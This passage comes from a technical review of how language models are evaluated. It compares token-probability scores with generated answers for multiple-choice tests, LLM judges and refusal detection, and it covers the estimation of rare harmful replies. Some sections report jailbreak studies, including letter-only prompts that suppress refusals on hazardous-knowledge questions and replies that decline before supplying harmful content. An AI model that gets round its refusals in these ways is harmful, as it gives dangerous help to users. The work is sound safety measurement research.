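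Gemma usually began its replies by repeating "Answer:", so the researchers also tried reading its third token instead of its first. This made its forced-choice answers slightly more stable, but still less stable than its free-text answers. They also tried PriDe, a method that corrects letter probabilities for a model's preference for particular letters. For Gemma and Llama 2 7B, the two models with mismatch rates above 50%, the corrected forced-choice answers were still more biased towards certain letters than the free-text answers.

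Stability isn't always good, however, because a model that refuses every version of a question counts as perfectly consistent. Such refusals must account for some of the advantage of Llama 2 7B's written answers. On the moral scenarios, the model never chose a letter in its written answers, so they showed no bias towards any letter.

### Newer models

The models in both studies date from 2023 and early 2024. Some newer models do write a bare letter when told to, but the size of the problem still varies greatly from model to model. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, scored Qwen3-14B on 1,000 MMLU questions in four ways. Three gave accuracies between 75.2% and 77.2%. The fourth, which compared the probabilities of the answer letters at the start of a chat reply, gave 21.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing. A similar comparison produced a gap of 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B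 and 1.6 points for Mistral 7B.

Token probabilities can overstate or understate how well a model scores when it generates answers. On a cybersecurity test in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), Gemma-4 scored 86.6% from token probabilities and 45.7% from generated answers, while Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% and 85.9%. Because the two models' scores changed in opposite directions, no fixed correction could convert one kind of score into the other.

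Generated answers can also be a poor standard for validation if the researcher extracts them badly. Verma applied three plausible extraction rules to the same 1,319 replies to mathematics problems and got accuracies of 54.6%, 87.9% and 90.4%. The worst rule often picked up a number from the middle of the working. A mismatch between forced-choice and free-text answers may therefore come from an extraction error, which is why the trained classifier in the 2024 studies matters.

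*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which forced-choice reads failed because the model was about to answer a different question. Each prompt quoted a reading-comprehension question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D. The prompt then asked how many of 100 readers who had seen only a short note would get that question right, and permitted the answers 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. On 118 of 120 such prompts, Qwen3-4B's most likely first token was a letter. The median total probability of the five permitted numbers was about 10<sup>−15</sup>.

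A forced read still produces a forecast from these tiny probabilities. Across three Qwen3 models, the forecasts had an AUROC of 0.49 for predicting whether a reader would answer correctly, which is no better than guessing. Guo and colleagues then supplied the start of the reply ("Out of 100 such readers, about") and scored the numbers after it, which raised the AUROC to 0.62. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) proposes this kind of prefilling as a general remedy. Here, prefilling put a number in the scored position, but the forecasts were still poor, with an average squared error slightly worse than that of a constant 50% forecast.

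However, a forced read can be useful even when the permitted tokens have almost no probability. Guo and colleagues also examined a confidence measure in lm-polygraph, a software library that estimates how likely a model's answers are to be correct. The measure uses the probability of "True" at a point where the Qwen3 models usually write a letter or label instead. The median combined probability of "True" and "False" was below one in ten million. But the share of it on "True" still predicted which of the models' answers were correct, with an AUROC of 0.66 on MMLU and 0.86 on trivia questions. A low answer-first rate is a good reason to distrust a forced read, but the score must be compared with the outcome to show whether it works.

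### Models as judges

Judge models often answer a forced-choice question about which of two responses is better. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) examined how forced reads affect measurements of position bias, a judge's tendency to favour a response because of where it appears. The usual test shows the judge each pair of responses in both orders and counts how often the verdict flips, meaning that the judge picks the same position both times instead of the same response.

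The researchers tested five open-weight judges of up to 8 billion parameters on two sets of response pairs. JudgeBench has 620 pairs, mostly on technical questions, and LLMBar has 419 on short instruction-following tasks. The prompt told the judge to answer with exactly one character. The researchers got the forced-choice verdict by comparing the probabilities of the two verdict tokens at the first output position. They got the free-text verdict by letting the judge write up to 500 tokens, or 1,500 if the first attempt contained no clear verdict. They counted a pair as answer-first only if a verdict token was the most likely first token in both orders of the two responses.

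The answer-first rate ranged from 0.506 for Qwen3-8B on JudgeBench to 1.000 for the same model on LLMBar. Changing the response labels from X and Y to 1 and 2 raised Qwen3-8B's JudgeBench rate from 0.506 to 0.676. The rate did not consistently rise or fall with model size, and was 0.663 for Qwen3-1.7B, 0.885 for Qwen3-4B and 0.506 for Qwen3-8B. Llama-3.1-8B answered first on 99.8% of JudgeBench pairs, but Villuri and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 9.5% for the same model with a multiple-choice prompt. Researchers therefore have to measure the rate for their own prompt and task.

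On the 924 pairs where a judge did not give its answer first, the verdict flipped 89.7% of the time under the forced read and 47.5% of the time after generation, a difference of 42 percentage points (95% interval: 37 to 47). In 827 of the 829 flips under the forced read, the verdict favored whichever response came first, so the forced read had measured a preference for the first label rather than a judgment about the responses.

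However, accuracy barely changed. The two methods differed by less than one percentage point in seven of the ten combinations of judge, test and labels, and by 6.7 points at most. Flip rates can differ even when accuracy is the same. A judge that always picks the first response is right in one order and wrong in the other, so its accuracy is 50% and its flip rate is 100%. A judge that guesses at random also has an accuracy of 50%, but its flip rate is 50%. Both methods were close to chance on the pairs where the judge didn't answer first, so the forced read mostly replaced one kind of wrong answer with another. The 47.5% flip rate after generation is about what random guessing would produce, so it is not in itself evidence of position bias.

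A judge model's output can open with one answer and end with another. Villuri and colleagues compared the opening token with the final verdict on 300 answer-first pairs for each of four judges. Among pairs with a readable verdict, the two differed on 5.5% for Qwen3-4B, 5.4% for Phi-3.5-mini, 2.8% for Qwen3-8B and none for Llama-3.1-8B. In a typical reversal, the output opened with "X" but the text that followed favored Y. A high answer-first rate does not rule out reversals, since the rate for Phi-3.5-mini was 97.1%.

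The researchers propose a hybrid procedure that accepts the first token if it is a verdict and generates a full reply only if it isn't. This avoided 85.5% of the generations, but it keeps the opening verdict even when the judge would have reversed it. The table compares flip rates under the forced read and the hybrid. In the rows where the judge almost always opens with a verdict, the two columns agree by construction.

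| Judge | Test | Labels | Answer-first rate | Flip rate, forced read | Flip rate, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | LLMBar | X/Y | 1.000 | 0.320 | 0.320 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | JudgeBench | X/Y | 0.998 | 0.582 | 0.582 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | JudgeBench | X/Y | 0.971 | 0.544 | 0.542 |
| Qwen3-4B | JudgeBench | X/Y | 0.885 | 0.658 | 0.594 |
| Qwen3-8B | JudgeBench | 1/2 | 0.676 | 0.905 | 0.783 |
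| Qwen3-1.7B | JudgeBench | X/Y | 0.663 | 0.875 | 0.787 |
| Qwen3-8B | JudgeBench | A/B | 0.661 | 0.847 | 0.700 |
| Qwen3-8B | JudgeBench | X/Y | 0.506 | 0.731 | 0.511 |

Qwen3-8B answered first more often with the labels 1 and 2 than with X and Y, but it also flipped more often under both methods. Choosing labels to raise the answer-first rate can therefore make a judge more biased.

The 42-point difference comes entirely from Qwen3 models, because the other two judges almost always answered first. It may not apply to larger models or other families, but it does apply to the common practice of taking a forced read of a judge. Dai and Patel did this with WildGuard, as described in the previous section, and software that restricts a judge's output to a set of allowed answers often does it too.

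### Demanding a letter can prevent a refusal

In the Llama 2 results, the model refused, but the forced-choice answer didn't show the refusal. A multiple-choice prompt can also stop the model from refusing. The forced-choice answer and the generated text then agree, but neither shows how the model responds to an ordinary question.

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* demonstrates this with WMDP, a test of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The researchers removed the options to make the questions open-ended. They sampled ten replies to each question from Llama-3.1-8B and eight from Qwen3-8B, then searched them for refusal phrases. Llama refused about 10% of the time and Qwen about 1.3%. When the researchers restored the options and told the models to output only a letter, the most likely first token was almost always a letter,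 even for questions that Llama had refused in at least six of its ten open-ended replies.

The models' letter accuracy was about the same on questions they often refused as on questions they never refused. A high score therefore shows that a model knows the answers, but not that it would give them to someone who asked.

To find out which part of the prompt was responsible, the researchers took 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form but answered correctly with a letter. When the prompt included the options but no instruction to reply with a letter, the opening token "I" had a probability of about 0.5. Adding the instruction reduced this to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. The instruction had the same effect in the system prompt as in the user's message.

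These are token scores, though, and when the prompt lists options, "I" might begin "I would choose C" rather than a refusal. The researchers confirmed that "I" nearly always signals a refusal, but they checked this only on open-ended questions. The fall from 0.5 to 0.05 may therefore overstate the fall in refusals, but the near absence of refusals under the letter instruction doesn't depend on this check.

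The researchers also disabled the ten attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that contributed most to the answer letters. In Llama, the probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of "I" rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers had little effect. These results suggest that choosing a letter competes with refusing, but the refusal signal recovered only slightly in Llama and not at all in Qwen.

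### The case for probabilities

In *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024) found that probabilities work better than direct questions for testing whether a model can tell which sentences are more plausible. They used pairs such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", and a model passed if it gave the more plausible sentence a higher probability. The base and instruction-tuned versions of three 7-billion-parameter models passed on 71% to 97% of pairs, depending on the model and the set of sentences. When the researchers instead asked the models about plausibility, using four different prompts, two of the three model families did no better than chance on any of them.

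The exception was the hardest set of sentences, where the instruction-tuned version of Mistral chose correctly 84% of the time with its best prompt, compared with 73% from sentence probabilities. People scored 95%. Instruction tuning made the sentence probabilities slightly less accurate in some cases.

This is good evidence that sentence probabilities reflect knowledge, but weaker evidence against using written answers to measure it. For three of the four prompts, Kauf and colleagues forced a choice by comparing the probabilities of permitted answers such as "1" and "2". Those comparisons mainly show that one kind of token score is better than another. For the fourth prompt, the models generated a rating from a fixed scale, and a supplementary test without the restriction gave similar results. None of the prompts invited the models to reason before answering.

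Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025), in *From Understanding to Generation*, asked whether probabilities could replace slow generative tests while a model is in training. They converted four tests covering mathematics, coding, trivia and reading comprehension into multiple-choice form by adding wrong answers. They scored the probability of each option's full text instead of its letter. For eight base models of up to 7 billion parameters, they correlated the two versions' scores across training checkpoints. The average Pearson correlation within a model was between 0.71 and 0.87, depending on the test and the type of wrong answers. The Spearman correlation between the two versions' rankings of the models was between 0.67 and 1.00. Together with an even faster method that scores only the correct answer, the conversion cut evaluation time by a factor of more than 35 on average.

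Scoring only the correct answer was much less reliable. Its average correlation within a model was 0.81 for mathematics, where the answer included the working, but 0.19 for reading comprehension, −0.19 for coding and −0.58 for trivia. A model can assign more probability to the correct answer and still give a wrong one a higher probability. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) also finds that the link between an answer's probability and its correctness depends on the task. The link was strongest on mathematics problems and often negative for base models on an instruction-following test.

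Nearly any two measures of ability rise together as a model trains, so the correlations across checkpoints would be high even if the measures disagreed about individual questions. The correlations also don't cover safety tests, which Hangya and colleagues excluded because they considered their models too small.

Scoring answers by their probabilities also has practical advantages. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), which introduces a set of university-level mathematics questions, points out that this method needs no parser, does not depend on decoding settings and gives the same score every time. But a repeatable score may still not match what the model would write.

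### Knowledge and behaviour

Most of these findings are compatible because some concern what a model has learned and others concern how it behaves. A researcher studying what a model has learned can reasonably use probabilities to get past a preamble or a refusal, but in a study of behavior the refusal is one of the results. Llama 2 7B's letter probabilities on 895 moral questions might have contained some information about what it had learned, even though it refused to answer any of them.

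The high correlations in Hangya and colleagues' study are also compatible with the high mismatch rates for Llama 2, because the correlations concern average scores for whole models, while the mismatch rates concern single questions. A developer can use the averages to see whether training is going well, but they would not help anyone find the particular questions on which a model will pick a harmful option.

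*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* argues that ranking options by probability reduces the effects of option order, while *Look at the Text* and the judge study found that forced reads make them worse. The papers probably disagree because their methods score different things. If researchers score the text of each option separately, as Hangya and colleagues did, the order of the options can't affect the result. But if they list the options together and compare the probabilities of the letters, a preference for "A" or for the first position can decide the answer.

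Propensity tests usually take the second form. For example, a test might give the model a dilemma and read the probabilities of an honest option A and a dishonest option B. The 2024 mismatch rates compare the forced-choice answer with one greedy reply for each order of the options. They show how often the top choice differs, but not whether a model with a renormalized probability of 0.7 on the dishonest option would choose it in 70% of sampled replies. Testing that requires many free-text replies to each dilemma, and would still measure what the model says it would do, not what it does as an agent.

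## Refusal scores compared with generated refusals

In response to an open-ended request, a model can refuse in its own words or switch between refusing and complying partway through. Several groups have compared token scores with the replies models generate to such requests. The scores predict refusals clearly better than chance, but their predictions are wrong for many individual prompts.

### A phrase found in most refusals

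*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* used a language model to label 11,000 replies from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to a mix of harmful and harmless prompts, the same replies discussed in the section on validation studies. The rubric had four kinds of refusal and five kinds of compliance. On a sample of 100 replies, the model's labels agreed closely with human ones (kappa = 0.934). Refusals made up 32.0% of the replies, and the phrase "I can't" covers about 88% of them. Yet the log-probability of that phrase at the start of the reply predicted refusal with an AUROC of only 0.764.

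Both figures can be true because the 88% describes only the refusals, while the AUROC also depends on how probable the phrase was on prompts the model answered. Suppose "I can't" has a probability of 0.6 on each of 100 borderline prompts, and the model replies once to each. It will refuse about 60 prompts and answer about 40, all with the same score. The score therefore can't separate the two groups, even though every refusal contains the phrase.

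The 12% of refusals in other wording explain only part of the shortfall. If they outscored answered prompts half the time, the refusals that did use the phrase must have outscored answered prompts (0.764 − 0.12 × 0.5) / 0.88 = 80% of the time. If they all scored below every answered prompt, that figure rises to 0.764 / 0.88 = 87%. In both cases, the score ranked many refusals that used the phrase below answered prompts.

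The average level of the score looks much better. On 2,500 harmful prompts, "I can't" had an average probability of 63.1%, and the model refused 62.7% of all the harmful prompts. This close match may be partly luck. If only 88% of refusals use the phrase, and no other replies begin with it, its average probability should be about 55%. (The paper also mentions a cutoff of about −28 for separating refusals from answers, which would be a probability below one in a trillion. That cutoff applies to the predictions of a regression fitted to the scores, not to the scores themselves.)

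The same paper allows a small test of whether the score tracks a change to the model. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 200 examples, half of them refusals of harmful requests and half answers to harmless ones. They trained two more versions after removing examples that seemed to teach the wrong behavior. A numerical rule picked the examples to remove for one version, and human reviewers picked them for the other. A judge labelled the first 30 tokens of each version's replies to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The table gives the average probability of "I can't" and the judged refusal rates, which are calculated from the paper's precision and recall figures.

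| Model version | Phrase probability, harmful prompts | Judged refusals, harmful prompts | Phrase probability, harmless prompts | Judged refusals, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63% | 74% | 0.6% | 4% |
| Trained on all 200 examples | 98% | 97% | 30% | 38% |
| Trained after removal by rule | 94% | 96% | 26% | 36% |
| Trained after removal by reviewers | 94% | 96% | 21% | 28% |

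On harmless prompts, the score ranks the four versions correctly but is 3 to 10 percentage points too low. On harmful prompts, it exaggerates the effect of the full training: the phrase probability rose by 35 points, but the judged refusal rate rose by only 23. With only 100 prompts, the second figure could easily be off by several points, but the gap may also come from the training data. The researchers had added "I can't provide this." to the start of every refusal in that data so that the refusals would match their score. The training therefore taught the model to use that phrase as well as to refuse more often, and both raise the score.

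### Following the score through a reply

Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, scored every token position in the reply instead of only the first. They tested four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters against three kinds of jailbreak, with 60 harmful requests for each of the 12 model-jailbreak combinations. At each position, they averaged the ten highest logits among tokens on a compliance list and subtracted the same average for a refusal list, so a positive margin favors compliance. The models replied under greedy decoding, and Llama Guard, a safety classifier, judged 285 of the 720 replies harmful.

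The simplest way to use the margin is to average it over the whole reply and predict a harmful response whenever the average is positive:

| | Judged harmful | Other replies |
|---|---|---|
| Average margin positive | 263 | 216 |
| Average margin not positive | 22 | 219 |

This cutoff catches 263 of the 285 harmful replies, a sensitivity of 92%, but correctly clears only 219 of the 435 others, a specificity of about 50%. Of the 479 replies it flags, 263 are harmful, a precision of 55%. A positive margin raises the probability of harmful content only from the base rate of 40% to 55%, while a negative margin lowers it to 9%. The cutoff is much better at ruling out harmful content than at confirming it. If only 1% of replies were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, the precision would be below 2%.

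Some of the 216 false alarms may be compliant replies with nothing harmful in them. The word lists are also crude. Park and colleagues split phrases into tokens, so the digit 1 from "Step 1" counts toward compliance wherever it occurs. The refusal list includes words such as "policy" and "illegal", which a compliant reply may well use.

Reading the margin over time helps because its value before the reply begins can be badly misleading. The average margin at that point was positive in all 12 combinations, including three in which no more than 5 of the 60 replies were harmful. A cutoff of zero at that point would have predicted compliance far too often. Later positions show whether and when refusal words overtake compliance words. For one question to Mistral 7B, the margin first fell below zero at the fifth token of a reply that wasn't harmful and at the 42nd token of one that was.

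How much this improves prediction depends on whether the replies are pooled. The table gives the AUROC for predicting a harmful reply, first for all 720 replies together and then averaged over the 12 combinations.

| Measure | All replies together | Average within combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Margin before the reply | 0.680 | 0.705 |
| Average over the first three tokens | 0.723 | 0.705 |
| Average over the first five tokens | 0.771 | 0.717 |
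| Average over the whole reply | 0.758 | 0.750 |
| Position where the margin first falls below zero | 0.784 | 0.679 |
| Search for refusal phrases in the text | 0.748 | 0.702 |

Crossing time is the best measure in the pooled data but the worst within combinations. Pooled results also reflect how well a measure separates risky combinations from safe ones. Within combinations, the first five tokens add almost no information beyond the margin before the reply. The average over the whole reply adds some, but it requires the finished text, which a judge can read directly.

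Even these averages are generous, because Park and colleagues oriented each measure separately for each combination so that a higher AUROC meant better separation. A measure that ranked replies in the wrong direction for one model would still have counted as informative. The individual results also vary widely. For one kind of jailbreak on Qwen2.5-7B, every measure was between 0.51 and 0.55, barely better than guessing. Some results for Llama-3.1-8B were above 0.9, but several of those are based on only three or five harmful replies.

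The timing can still be useful in practice. Park and colleagues tried stopping any reply whose margin had not fallen below zero within five tokens and substituting a standard refusal. This reduced the share of harmful replies from 39.6% to 13.1%. The rule didn't stop any replies to ordinary harmless questions, but it stopped 46.0% of replies to harmless requests written in the same formats as the jailbreaks. Adding a condition on the margin before the reply reduced that to 12.6%. If the rule worked as described, the margin must also have fallen below zero within five tokens in every reply to an ordinary harmless question, so a negative margin is not specific to refusals.

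*Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2026) reports AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.98 for a first-token refusal score on four models, and 0.84 for the four together.

### Shared openings

Many errors occur because refusals and answers can begin with the same token. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* reports that, on the open-ended questions described in the previous section, "I" opened 99.5% of Llama-3.1-8B's 3,713 refusals and 1.7% of its 32,967 other replies. Because refusals were the minority, about 13% of the replies beginning with "I" were still answers. "I" or "As" opened 94.4% of Qwen3-8B's refusals and 0.8% of its other replies. Because Qwen3-8B refused far less often than Llama-3.1-8B, about 40% of its replies with those openings were answers.

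The true figures are probably somewhat worse, because the researchers searched for particular phrases and counted refusals worded differently as answers. The counts also describe the token the model actually wrote, not its probability beforehand. A score has to predict both the opening and what follows, which is one reason the AUROC of a score based on the opening is only 0.764 even though the opening itself identifies refusals so well.

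*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) examines pairs of prompts in which a model refused a harmful request but complied with a reworded version. The two replies began with the same word in 102 of 1,018 pairs for Llama-3.1-8B (10.0%) and 82 of 1,504 for a small Gemma 2 model (5.5%). This overlap was rare for most kinds of rewording but very common for a few. An average error rate of 5% or 10% would therefore understate the errors seen by a company whose users favoured one of those few.

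Kumar and Ahuja describe two cases in which the first token was misleading. In one, the model declined in its opening sentence and then supplied the harmful content. In the other, the reply began with the token that usually starts a refusal, but the token had a different meaning there, and the harmful content came in the middle of a longer reply. Counting either reply as a refusal would make the model look safer than it was. They also noticed that their judge tended to label some replies of the second kind as harmless, so the score and the judge could make the same mistake.

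### Late refusals

A reply can also begin like an answer and turn into a refusal. In Park and colleagues' data, the margin was positive before the first token but negative on average over the reply in 174 of the 435 harmless replies, compared with 22 of the 285 harmful ones. Under an opening-token score, those 174 would have counted as likely compliance. The labels recorded only whether the content was harmful, so some of the 174 may have been refusals that followed an introductory sentence, and others harmless attempts at the task.

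Adding more refusal words to the list for the first token wouldn't correct this error, because that token may show no sign of the refusal. The researcher has to generate more of the reply, which loses some of the computation saved by using token scores. The number of tokens needed depends on the model and the type of request, and the researcher can find it only by comparing short openings with complete replies.

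### Unlisted wording

Token lists also miss refusals that use unexpected words, and this problem may be growing. *Refusal Steering* (2025), a study of how models handle sensitive topics, argues that phrase patterns are ineffective for the newest models because they refuse in so many ways. Some reasoning models respond with government propaganda or try to persuade the user of a different account of events. These replies have no standard opening, and people could reasonably disagree about whether they are refusals. The researchers used a language model as a judge instead of matching phrases.

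An alternative to a list is to use the probabilities of all possible first tokens. Kainan and Zychlinski recorded these for about 3,000 chats and gave each chat the most common class among its three nearest neighbours. Across seven models, the F1 score for refusals, which combines precision and recall, was between 0.987 and 0.999. This is far better than the results above, but the test was much easier because Kainan and Zychlinski labelled a chat as a refusal if it ended in a harmful request, whether or not the model refused it. The high scores therefore show that first-token probabilities distinguish harmful requests from thanks, greetings and ordinary conversation.

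Two of their observations suggest that the probabilities also reflect the reply that follows. Some harmless prompts had probabilities close to those of the refusal group because they lacked information, such as a request to translate "the sentence below" with no sentence below it. The models tended to answer these by explaining that they couldn't help. The researchers also asked for a Black Forest cake recipe, with and without a system prompt that forbade the model to give one. The ban moved the first-token probabilities towards the refusal group, although the request was harmless. This comparison is a better test than the F1 scores because it changes the expected reply without changing the request, but the paper reports it for only one request and gives no error rate.

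### Training a refusal token

Developers can also build a clearer refusal signal into the model. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on replies that each began with one of two new tokens, one for refusals and one for answers. The refusal token marks all refusals, however they are worded, and nothing else, so its probability serves as a refusal score. Developers can change the refusal rate without retraining by setting the probability above which the model begins with the refusal token.

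The test set had 1,379 questions, and the model was supposed to decline 1,000 of them. Those 1,000 included unsafe requests, incomplete questions, questions with no definite answer, and requests for things the model couldn't do. The other 379 resembled questions it should decline but were fine to answer. When the model began with the refusal token, a judge labelled 1,019 of the replies as refusals and 29 as answers, so the token matched the judge's label 97% of the time. When it began with the answer token, the judge labelled 277 replies as answers and 46 as refusals, so the token matched 86% of the time.

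Many of the 29 mismatches after the refusal token came from questions about the model's own opinions or feelings. The model would say that as an AI it had no opinions, then describe what scientists or the public think. Whether that counts as a refusal depends on the rubric. When the researchers checked 150 of the judge's labels by hand, 12 of the 13 errors were qualified answers that the judge had marked as answers but that were refusals under the rubric. The refusal token may therefore be more accurate than the counts suggest. This kind of error can't explain the 46 refusals that followed the answer token.

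The token also made the model more consistent. The model gave the same type of response in all five sampled replies on 87% of questions, compared with 81% for a model trained without the token.

The token's probability is less reliable than the token itself. Jain and colleagues found a calibration error (the average gap between predicted and observed refusal rates) of 0.27, which fell only to 0.23 when they applied a temperature of 2 to the probabilities. A developer who wants a 10% refusal rate therefore can't choose the right threshold from the probabilities alone. With a threshold of 0.1, the model refused 22.8% of the questions it should have answered, compared with 13.3% without a threshold, although it also refused more of the questions it should have refused.

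A version with a separate token for each of five kinds of refusal gave finer control. Jain and colleagues chose thresholds for two of the tokens by treating the model's first token as the label, which took one forward pass per question and no judge. These thresholds also worked on generated text. When the researchers generated and judged full replies, the F1 score rose from 0.935 to 0.946, and the rate of wrong refusals hardly changed (11.6% before, 11.9% after). However, they chose the thresholds on the same questions they used for the test, so the gain may be smaller on new ones.

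Using trained tokens requires fine-tuning the model, and results for one model don't validate the opening-token scores of another. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* describes a later method for existing models that checks a short stretch of generated text instead of a probability. The researchers started with a standard list of refusal openings and added ones specific to each model. To find these, they generated replies to a separate set of prompts, looked for refusals that the standard list had missed, and kept only openings that rarely began an answer. The method generates a reply by greedy decoding and stops as soon as the text no longer matches any opening on the list. If the text still matches, the user gets the greedy refusal. Otherwise, the model starts again and samples a reply in the usual way.

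At a temperature of 2, this raised the share of greedy refusals that remained refusals from 91.9% to 98.3%. At least 98.1% of the prompts that the models would have answered still went to ordinary sampling, and checking the opening added only 2.2% to 4.3% to the typical response time for those prompts. A few generated tokens can therefore identify most refusals with little delay, provided that the list fits the model. But the method treats any reply that begins with a listed opening as a refusal, even if the reply declines in its first sentence and then complies.

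## Estimating rare behaviour from output probabilities

Counting replies works when a model refuses a third of its prompts, but it can miss a behaviour that occurs once in several thousand replies. Angell and colleagues demonstrated this with 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests that a safe model should decline, without using jailbreaks. From each of five models, they generated one greedy reply and 10,000 replies sampled at temperature 1 for every request. A judge model rated each reply from 0 to 1, and they counted replies rated 0.75 or higher as harmful.

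| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe under greedy decoding. With a few samples per request, Llama gives harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen, but after about 1,000 samples the order reverses.

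The last column is very sensitive to false alarms by the judge. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply to 63% of requests, even if the model never produced anything harmful. This judge seems to do better, because even if every flagged Olmo reply were a mistake, the false-alarm rate would be only about one in 50,000. Most of Llama's 74.0% is therefore probably real, unless the judge makes more mistakes on Llama's refusals than on Olmo's.

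Even if none of 10,000 sampled replies is harmful, the true probability of a harmful reply could still be about 3 in 10,000. Calculating it exactly would require adding up the probabilities of all harmful replies, and there are too many to list. Researchers have tried to estimate it by adding up the probabilities of only the most likely continuations, by reweighting replies from a less safe version of the model, by extrapolating from that version to the original, and by forecasting from a small set of prompts to a larger one.

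### Adding up likely continuations

Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, propose a method called bounded continuation analysis. It builds a tree of possible replies to one prompt, as follows:

1. Take the most probable next tokens until their probabilities add up to at least α, but never take more than k tokens.
2. Do the same after each of those tokens, and continue until every branch is L tokens long.
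3. Have a judge model label the text of each finished branch as harmful or not.
4. Multiply the token probabilities along each harmful branch, and add up the results.

The total is called the harmful mass. Kapoor and colleagues do not rescale the probabilities of the tokens they keep, so the probability of the discarded tokens counts as unknown. If the judge labels the branches correctly, the harmful mass is a lower bound on the probability that a sampled reply starts in a harmful way.

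The limit may be far too low, because the tree is small. Kapoor and colleagues set α to 0.99, k to 2 and L to 8, which gives at most 256 branches of eight tokens each. If two tokens were always enough to reach 0.99, the tree would cover at least 0.99<sup>8</sup> = 92% of the probability. But if the top two tokens had a combined probability of 0.9 at every step, it would cover only 43%. In the example from earlier sections, where "I" had a probability of 0.62 and "Sure" 0.12, the tree would keep those two openings and discard the rest, which have a combined probability of 0.26 and lead to almost half of the harmful responses. Reports of the harmful mass should therefore always include the unknown mass.

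The 0.99 cutoff can also exclude very rare behaviours. Suppose "I" has a probability of 0.995 and "Sure" has 0.004. "I" alone exceeds the cutoff, so the tree has no branch for "Sure", although sampling would produce it in four of every thousand replies on average. The method can reveal a substantial risk that greedy decoding does not show, but it will often miss risks of one in a thousand or less.

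Eight tokens also give the judge little text to judge. "Sure, here are some ways to make" is about eight tokens long and contains nothing harmful, so a judge that labels it harmful is predicting the rest of the reply from the request and the compliant opening. The harmful mass is therefore closer to the probability of a compliant opening than to the probability of a harmful response.

To check the method, Kapoor and colleagues put 30 harmful requests into 18 known jailbreak formats, which gave 540 prompts per model. They sampled 100 replies to each prompt and correlated the harmful mass with the share of replies judged harmful. The table also shows the harmful mass for 100 requests without a jailbreak. None of the four models gave a harmful greedy reply to any of those.

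| Model | Harmful mass without a jailbreak | Spearman correlation, 540 prompts | Pearson correlation, 540 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.004 | 0.716 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.004 | 0.733 | 0.83 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.211 | 0.611 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.002 | 0.534 | 0.79 |

These correlations are respectable for such short fragments. One model (Qwen2.5-7B) judged the branches and a different one judged the sampled replies, so the agreement can't be explained by one judge making the same mistakes on both. Some requests and jailbreak formats produce more harmful replies than others, but the association remained when Kapoor and colleagues controlled for both in a mixed-effects regression.

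For Llama, the Pearson correlation is much higher than the Spearman correlation. This pattern would arise if the harmful mass separated the few prompts with high rates from the rest but misordered the many prompts with low rates. Ties would contribute, since 100 replies are too few to distinguish a rate of one in a thousand from zero. This check is least informative at low rates, where a measure of hidden risk would be most useful.

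The correlations support claims about ranking but not about rates. They also don't show whether the tree predicts harmful replies better than an opening-token score, which takes one forward pass. The tree takes up to 255 passes and up to 256 calls to the judge. Generating 100 replies of 300 tokens still takes far more computation from the tested model, about 30,000 passes.

### Importance sampling

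Importance sampling is a standard statistical method for rare events. Instead of waiting for the original model to produce a harmful reply, researchers sample from a modified version that produces them more often. They then correct for the modification by weighting each harmful reply. If p is the probability of a reply under the original model, q is its probability under the modified one, and h is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k replies is

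estimated probability of harm = (1/k) × Σ<sub>i</sub> h(y<sub>i</sub>) × p(y<sub>i</sub> | x) / q(y<sub>i</sub> | x)

Suppose there are only two possible harmful replies to a prompt:

| Harmful reply | Probability, original model | Probability, modified model | Weight (p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00008 | 0.2 | 0.0004 |
| B | 0.00002 | 0.3 | 0.00007 |

The original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts, so a tester who drew 500 samples from it would probably see none. The modified model gives a harmful reply half the time. The average weighted result is 0.2 × 0.0004 + 0.3 × 0.00007, or about 0.0001, which matches the original model's rate.

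The weights are exact because the text of each reply is already known when the researcher calculates them. Either model can score a finished reply in a single pass, and the logarithm of the weight is the difference between the two log-probabilities, added up over all the tokens:

ln weight = Σ<sub>t</sub> [ ln p(y<sub>t</sub> | x, earlier tokens) − ln q(y<sub>t</sub> | x, earlier tokens) ]

Importance sampling uses log-probabilities, as scoring one fixed sentence does, but it isn't limited to one wording. It samples replies with different wordings, a judge assesses each complete reply, and the log-probability is needed only for that exact text. The probabilities must reflect the decoding settings that users get. If the deployed decoder discards unlikely tokens, a reply that contains a discarded token has a weight of zero.

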